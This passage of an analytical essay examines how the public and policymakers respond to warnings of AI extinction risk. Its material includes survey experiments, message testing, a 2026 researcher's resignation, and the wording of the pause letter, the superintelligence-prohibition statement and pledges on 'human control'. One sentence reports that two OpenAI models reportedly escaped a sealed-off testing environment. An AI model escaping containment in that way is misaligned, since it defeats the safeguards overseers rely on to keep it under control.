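| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
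| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The average on a five-point scale would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest stayed where they were.

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of present harms should have fallen, but six of those seven ratings rose slightly. The one fall is the largest change in the table and only just failed the corrected test, so it deserves some weight. But the same rating rose slightly in the June experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

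Participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely, even after they had read about existential threats. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were comparing human extinction with biased software. Some may have pictured a much milder catastrophe. Others may have rated the impact of biased software at eight or nine out of ten, which left little room to rate extinction higher.

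This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't immediately make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming coverage. Ratings also don't require people to choose between the two dangers, as they may have to when deciding how to spend their limited time for politics. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the first two experiments, but their article relies mainly on the ratings. Andrew Ng was worried about regulators' time, which a survey of the public can't test.

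### One reading session

The same experiments are evidence that warnings persuade people, because headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them. It is less clear whether people also came to think such a disaster was more likely, because the researchers measured capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised after the first experiment that this question mixed several things together. In addition, the control group read nothing, so some of the change may come from reading any news about AI.

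A longer text seems to change opinions more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, included a "Doomsday" condition to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Between January and May 2026, they paid 100 Americans to answer questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. In one excerpt, the writers warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers kept the answers of the 97 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

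They report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if people's views changed as they are if nothing changed.

| Topic | Evidence | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 for a change | Less positive |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | 37 for a change | Less confident |
| Humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive | |
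| AI replacing human workers | 7 for no change | |
| Responsibility of users for harm | 5 for no change | |
| Responsibility of developers for harm | 3 for no change | |

The enormous first figure is a Bayes factor, which measures how strong the evidence for a shift is, not how large the shift is. A small shift can produce a very large Bayes factor if nearly everyone shares it.

The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks. To avoid repeating themselves, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the later questions, rather than the reading, may have made the answers more pessimistic. People who read neutral texts in the rest of the study answered the same two sets of questions and could have served as a control group, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. The finding about society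 doesn't have this problem, though some people may have guessed from the reading what answer the researchers expected.

The articles clearly made people think worse of AI in general, but it is unclear whether they convinced anyone that humans could lose control of it, which is the topic closest to extinction. Participants also read more carefully than most people read a newspaper story. They spent 38 minutes on the task on average and had to show that they had understood the text.

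The study mainly tested wording. Critics of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to machines, say it makes people overestimate AI. The researchers gave 718 people neutral articles in either anthropomorphic or plain versions. The anthropomorphic version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of AI tested, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on every outcome but one, for which it was inconclusive.

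So a text's subject seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least in one sitting. Wording still matters in a risk statement, because replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses the claim, whereas replacing "think" with "mechanisms" leaves it much the same.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Neither experiment shows what would get people to act. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI, tried to find out in October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans who compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.

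They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from a small set. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different other messages.

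Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of the four, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure the effect of any of them. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 of every 100 readers to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 28. The jobs message would rank first, as it would if the numbers were three and none. But a campaigner would do well with either message in the first case and should drop the extinction message in the second. A score of zero means only that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst, not that it had no effect. Nor does a negative score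 mean that the message put people off.

People also had to predict what would move them, and they may have been wrong. The Foundation's own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. A better test would show each person one message, or none, and count how many signed a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first two experiments to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

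Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health average from about zero to below zero. The existential messages may also have been poor examples of their theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. An average also hides any small group that finds extinction by far the most compelling reason to act. The researchers recognise that such people exist, because early warnings of mortal danger moved the researchers themselves to work on AI safety, but they think they are unusual. They may be right, but a few thousand such people can still help a movement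 a great deal.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The authors had a stake in the result because the Foundation had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes. It based that choice on a survey in five countries, in which 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But the authors also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had good reason to welcome an effective message about it. They hope that anger about harm to children will lead to safety testing and audits that also reduce the larger danger, but admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

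### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low ranking. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they may dismiss the message that reminded them.

Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubles every four months, it will be eight times as great after a year and 512 times as great after three. Most people would guess much lower, so a forecast that depends on such growth feels unrealistic to them.

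The researchers also point to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to them. A parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but people have seen machines take over the world only in films.

The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from evidence on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Some of the explanation also fits their own figures badly. They measured public interest by Google searches between 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out but stayed very low, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. People looked for these stories even though they were also about death, which the self-reference effect explains better than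 the avoidance of death does.

Frightening messages have worked better in other campaigns than terror management theory would suggest. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behaviour by describing the harm that will follow if they don't. They combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in all. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who received one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

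But the messages worked better under some conditions that are hard for a warning of extinction to meet. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would work. It was also larger for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for something they have to keep doing. A leaflet on bowel cancer can direct readers to a clinic, but most people who hear that AI might kill everyone have no similar way to protect themselves. They could write to a politician, but one letter changes very little, and it would make them no safer than a neighbour who didn't write.

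Most of that research is about health, where the person who acts is the person who benefits. Climate change is closer to AI in this respect. "Fear Won't Do It", a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, examined how people in Britain responded to pictures of climate change. Dramatic pictures caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but also made it seem distant and left people feeling unable to do anything. Pictures connected with everyday life, such as ways to save energy at home, made people feel more able to act.

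O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's paper contradicts the meta-analysis less than its title suggests. They asked small groups how pictures made them feel, while most of the studies in the meta-analysis compared people who had received a frightening message with people who had not. Both found that it matters whether people think they can do something. The pictures that made people feel able to act may also have made them think that insulating a loft was enough.

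### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The events of September 2026 are difficult to explain if extinction warnings leave the public indifferent. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his complaint that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

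*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two earlier resignations. The latest figure for Coxon comes from *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026).

| Who resigned | When | Quoted warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
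| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 115 million by the next day |

Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg at one point describes the views as "over 100 million accounts", but X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can be counted several times and may not have read it. Even a small fraction of that figure would be a very large audience. Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

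The claim that talk of extinction can't attract public attention is therefore wrong, or at least out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues based it on search data that end a year earlier, and they warned that such data fluctuate with the news. The fairest test would be to extend their graph to September 2026. Google Trends measures a search's popularity relative to the highest point on the graph, so the extended graph would also show whether Coxon attracted as much interest as the stories about suicide.

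It is harder to say why this warning spread when others had not. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that people inside and outside the industry had raised the same concerns before. The quoted phrases differ a good deal, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical". Leike criticised a company's priorities, and the words people repeated from Sharma did not name a danger. Coxon wrote of "our lives", which makes the danger personal, and people tend to remember information better when it relates to themselves (the self-reference effect).

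Coxon also gave readers less reason to suspect his motives than the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement did. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and so had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Lichtenberg favours public opinion as the explanation, rather than anything in the post. In 2023 the public had few complaints about AI companies. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Several pollsters found that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, about when Sharma resigned, so Coxon had a much angrier audience than Sharma did. If this is right, it supports Trippenbach and colleagues in an unexpected way, because worries about bills and jobs would have made people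 more willing to listen to a warning about extinction.

Luck may have played a part as well. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can start because a few popular accounts happen to share a post early. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 115 million views are no evidence that he is more likely to be right than Sharma. Nobody can tell from a single case how much the wording, the sacrifice, the timing and luck each contributed.

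### After the surge

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that attention to AI risk surged and then grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Any change in opinion that month therefore had more than one possible cause. Concern was also rising beforehand, as McClain and Park had reported in August.

Polls found growing worry about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its survey to that week's warnings. Neither poll could compare people who had heard the news with people who had not. The party gap suggests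 that a warning can reach everyone but persuade some groups much more than others.

There is less evidence that warnings mobilise people. Coxon's appeal for action, quoted in Fortune (2026), begins "If you are a lab researcher" and was not addressed to the public. Other readers who believed the warning had nothing to do except share the post, which people did. This fits the British research on climate pictures, in which alarming images caught people's attention without making them feel able to act.

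Some action followed in the autumn. In October, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered a campaign called Team Human. Its issue after the November midterm elections was headlined "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", though the Center wants such candidates to do well. Voters angry about a data centre or an electricity bill might also have chosen them without thinking about extinction.

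Repeating The Argument's question about voters' top two issues would show whether more voters name AI now than before Coxon resigned. Pollsters would also need to ask those who name AI which danger they had in mind, because a rise could come from concern about electricity bills rather than fear of extinction.

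## What changes when a short statement calls for action?

The signers of the 22-word statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but not on how to do it. Other public statements have gone further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI. In September 2025 three organisations urged governments to set "red lines" for AI, and a month later FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In November 2026 *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused a single company, Anthropic, of recklessness.

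| Text | Request | Left undefined | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | How to measure "more powerful" | Over 30,000 |
| Red lines call | Governments should agree on international limits by the end of 2026 | Which limits | Over 200 at the launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Who prohibits, and how much consensus and support is enough | Over 32,000 |
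| MisAnthropic Statement | "We" must reject one company's attempt to gain power | What rejecting it involves | Over 1,000 in the first week |

### Six months without a stronger model

The pause letter came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers asked every lab to stop training stronger models, and recommended independent audits, public funding for safety research and tracking of large computing centres.

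There was no agreed way to measure "more powerful than GPT-4," although the phrase sounds exact. FLI suggested measuring the computation used in training, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, and a better training method can produce a stronger model with less computation. The words "at least" also left the length of the pause open, so people hoping for anything from six months to sixty years could sign.

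Critics objected to the request for opposing reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite pause because he thought it might take decades to learn how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and others called the letter sensationalist and thought it diverted attention from present harms. Bill Gates doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Sam Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5.

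Altman could not have made either complaint about the 22-word statement, because it contains no technical proposal and no claim about any company's plans. A request with a date can also fail publicly. The six months passed without a pause, and companies went on to spend far more on training larger models. Some observers still credit the letter with making governments more urgent about AI, so the signers may have got part of what they wanted without the pause they asked for.

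The letter's signatories did not all sign for the same reason. It warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control over AI. Gary Marcus signed it, although he later called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. Readers who assumed that everyone who signed feared extinction would have been wrong about him.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a misreading that affected people who had not signed the letter. He declined to sign it because he thought it deeply flawed, but was glad at the time that it existed. By October 2025 he had decided he was wrong to be glad. He writes that for years people had used the letter "as a club" against anyone who said advanced AI might be dangerous, insisting that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. He says this is usually untrue, and that the letter also weakened the 22-word statement, which followed two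 months later.

Zvi gives no count of such cases, and the guess is sometimes right, since people such as David Krueger do want to stop the race. But Zvi's account is plausible. Readers tend to infer a request when a warning contains none, and after March 2023 there was a famous one they could assume.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sealed-off testing environment. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, whereas few people from the leading labs had signed the pause letter. "Pacing" is a softer word than "pause" because it doesn't specify a speed, and the employees committed themselves to less by asking for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

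### Red lines without the lines

The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The first signers included ten Nobel laureates and a former president of Colombia. They wanted governments to agree on what AI must never do, and to create an independent organisation to enforce the agreement. They left the specific limits open but suggested some, such as bans on bioweapon design, mass surveillance, AI that copies itself without human permission, and AI that impersonates people.

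A red line can apply to how people use AI or to how AI behaves, which determines who has to obey it. If a government bans the use of AI for mass surveillance, the police must not use it that way, even if their software allows it. If the government instead bans AI from helping with mass surveillance, developers must build AI that refuses, even when the police ask. Two governments could therefore each announce a red line on surveillance but impose duties on different people.

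Gizmodo's headline, "AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something", was a little unfair, because the signers had set a deadline and asked for enforcement. But they had left governments to settle the most difficult part, presumably because any particular list would have lost them support.

The call still met opposition to its method, even though it left out the limits. Days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He may not have been answering Ressa specifically, but his objection would have applied to any limits that an international body enforced.

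Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over the department's request that the company drop contract terms ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded by calling for limits on military AI, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed a bill to put Anthropic's limits into law. Both limits resembled examples of red lines that Ressa's co-signers had suggested. A person could favour red lines in general and take either side of the dispute.

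### Thirty words on superintelligence

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence falls between the pause letter and the 22-word statement in how much the signers ask for. In 30 words, they call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for ending it. The first signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, several religious leaders and Prince Harry. FLI's announcement named none of the AI company heads who had signed in 2023.

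The 30-word statement doesn't define superintelligence. In the preamble, FLI describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". But FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not plan a building project might meet only the second definition. The choice of definition could therefore determine whether the prohibition already applied to a company's next model.

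Two well-known supporters described the requested "prohibition" in opposite ways in that press release. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the request "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's version resembles the rules for medicines, which companies may not sell until a regulator approves them. But drug companies may develop and test a medicine before approval, while the signers would prohibit development itself. The signers also don't specify who would impose the prohibition, in which countries, or what would happen to someone who violated it.

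With the phrase "not lifted before", the signers set two conditions for lifting the prohibition, without agreeing that it must be lifted once both are met. Some readers will expect only a delay, just as a child told "no pudding before you've eaten your peas" expects pudding after the peas. Others will take it to mean "never". One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

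The phrase "broad scientific consensus" may remind readers of climate science, where at least 97% of the research agrees that humans are warming the planet. The signers give no percentage and don't say whose opinion counts. They want agreement that development "will be done safely and controllably", which is a prediction about the developers as well as the technology. A scientist might believe that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely, yet expect the actual laboratories to skip precautions. The signers also set no threshold for "safely". Zvi, who signed, would accept some risk, though far less than there is now. He doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe.

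**"Strong public buy-in"** could mean a majority in a poll, a vote in a legislature or the absence of large protests. The phrase also doesn't specify which public. A superintelligence built in California would affect Indians as well as Americans, so if Americans approved and Indians did not, signers could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

### Would anyone sign the detailed version?

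Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, thought this vagueness hid the choice that a prohibition would involve. He called the statement counterproductive and argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". If only one country prohibited superintelligence, another could build it, so the prohibition would have to be global. A body able to stop every company and government would need enormous power, and Ball feared creating such a body more than he feared doing without one. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter, although the prohibition would not cover chatbots or medical software that fall well short of superintelligence.

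The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can state a goal before they have a plan to reach it. He argued that a vague statement creates common knowledge that many people share the goal, and they can then work on specific plans. He questioned Ball's assumptions about what the plan would have to look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly called for a ban before defining "child" or "labour".

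Ball answered that governments can enforce limits on child labour far more easily. Zvi didn't see why that mattered to the principle, but it affects whether the principle is worth adopting. A country that takes children out of its own factories does some good even if its neighbours do nothing. The benefit of prohibiting superintelligence at home depends more on enforcement everywhere else, because if a neighbour builds one that escapes control, the harm would cross the border.

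The replies show that Ball held the statement to a standard that its alternatives would also fail. Zvi points out that "build superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible" is not an attractive sentence to sign either. Another supporter, Simeon, noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without giving anyone unlimited power. Ball prefers small practical improvements, but a person can want both those and a prohibition. Still, he is right that 32,000 signatures on the principle don't show that any detailed version would have 32,000 supporters, or even 1,000.

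The exchange also showed how hard it is to predict which words will put people off. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the part he paraphrased as "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. The word "proven" was also Ball's own paraphrase of a condition that asked for consensus.

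### Sixty-four per cent against five

FLI published a US poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should build superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", 73% favored robust regulation, and only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development".

The 64% and the 5% add up to 69%, so at least 31% of people gave neither answer, and someone can want robust regulation with or without a prohibition. The two figures therefore can't be read as the two sides of a vote. Tegmark nevertheless said, on the basis of the 5%, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% must include everyone who was unsure, as well as people who would be content with a few safety tests.

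The wording probably helped the organisers. Few people would choose to develop something before scientists agree that it is safe, and "unregulated" makes the status quo sound careless. If the pollsters asked people to agree or disagree, acquiescence bias may also have added a few points to the 64%. Zvi reported the result as 64% agreement "on this", meaning the statement, though those people had not agreed to the statement itself. The poll result doesn't mention a prohibition, a global enforcer or public buy-in.

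Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll suggests that support for a stop depends heavily on the other options offered. When people could choose a slowdown instead, 30% chose a stop until someone could evaluate safety, compared with 64% in FLI's poll, even though worry about AI had grown between the two polls. The polls asked about different kinds of AI, so the options may not explain the whole gap. A better test would randomly split one sample, giving half FLI's wording and asking the other half whether the government should forbid American companies to build superintelligence even if China might build it first.

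The low support for leaving things alone is easier to believe because polls with other wordings, such as AP-NORC's, point the same way. Most Americans seem to want more caution than they are getting, but FLI's numbers don't show that most want a prohibition.

The poll also raises a problem for the statement's second condition, public buy-in. People who would wait "until" scientists agree have indicated that such agreement might change their minds. If a scientific consensus formed, much of the public buy-in might follow, and the second condition would then add little to the first.

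### Three sentences about one company

The Center for AI Safety published the 22-word statement in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the signers. By November 2026, the Center was attacking his company. The MisAnthropic Statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

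The statement is 69 words long, the same length as the resolution at the end of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, but its signers make many more claims. They write that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, although the company warns that such AI could "concentrate power and escape human control". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened" its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power".

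Some of this is easier to check than anything in the 22-word statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center based the charge about pledges on Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its AI became too dangerous. A reader can compare the old policy with the new one. The claim in "reckless attempt to amass power" is harder to check and, because of the grammar, easy to overlook. Even someone who argued that we must *not* reject the reckless attempt would be granting that there is one and that it is reckless.

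The signers rarely agree about AI. They include Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who runs a group that campaigns to pause it. Others are the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company. The list also includes people who had disagreed about the extinction warning: Krueger, who initiated it; Bill McKibben, who signed it; Huw Price, who defended taking such dangers seriously; and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer survey questions about those dangers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

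The wording made this mixture possible because the signers report what Anthropic warns of without saying that they believe it. A signer can accuse the company of recklessness if they think self-improving AI could kill everyone, or of hypocrisy or false advertising if they think the danger is imaginary. "Self-serving regulation" also allows different readings. Constantin writes that the Center accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, which would trouble a supporter of strict rules. An opponent of regulation could read the same phrase as a complaint that Anthropic wants rules that hold back smaller competitors.

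Signers can hold very different views, as Marcus and Nate Soares do. In September, Marcus had published an article whose title told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that AI is not going to kill all humans. The day after the launch, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), made his own case against the company in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He criticised Amodei for changing the subject when Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans. Soares was also more hesitant in his post than in the text he had signed. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, and was confident only that anyone who does so has a duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

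Naming one company can suggest that the others are better. The organisers guard against this in their introduction, where they write that "Anthropic and its rivals" are all racing to build superintelligence. They explain that they chose Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. But the introduction is separate from the three sentences, and people who read only those sentences may well conclude that OpenAI or Google is safer.

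Readers can also question the signers' motives, as they did with the company heads in 2023. Several signers run AI businesses or invest in them, and some might gain if Anthropic lost customers. The Center for AI Safety also described its own part in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it "joined" a coalition, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that it had led the statement, and Constantin also calls it the organiser. None of this makes the charges false, but a reader who saw only the press release would have thought the coalition had formed without the Center.

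Anthropic does not seem to have answered the three sentences in any detail. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company had already defended its "strongest safeguards" in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation raised similar doubts. According to Soares, AI companies usually answer that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. This responds to the charge of racing but does not explain why a company should drop a promise to pause.

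### "Human control"

Governments have also found wording that almost everyone can accept. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham appeals to nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. City AM reported that the MP Darren Jones had written to Burnham in September to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. Jones argued that governments had to step in whether the warnings were about "the end of humanity" or were "marketing hype". A compact may be less binding than a treaty, and Britain will negotiate it after the deadline that Ressa and her co-signers set.

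The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control...*, noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

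Being involved in a decision is different from controlling it. Suppose an AI picks a target, and an officer has four seconds to cancel the strike. She is involved, but she can do little except trust the machine. If she chooses the target and the AI only steers the missile, she has much more control, though "human control" could describe either arrangement. Outside the military the phrase is even vaguer, and could mean that somebody approves each action an AI takes, that somebody can switch it off, or that people decide how fast the technology develops. It also doesn't specify which people, so a government that censors its chatbots and a company that answers only to its own board can both truthfully say that humans are in control.

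Hardly anyone will argue for the opposite, so leaders risk little by accepting the phrase. China and the United States had earlier made a narrower promise, that they would not leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. Each side knows what would break that promise, even if neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it. When he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, Tristan Harris described it more broadly, writing that Xi Jinping had asked for an agreement that "no AI be used" in the two countries' nuclear command systems. A country could use AI to detect incoming missiles, leave the decision to launch to its president, and still keep the promise the two governments made.
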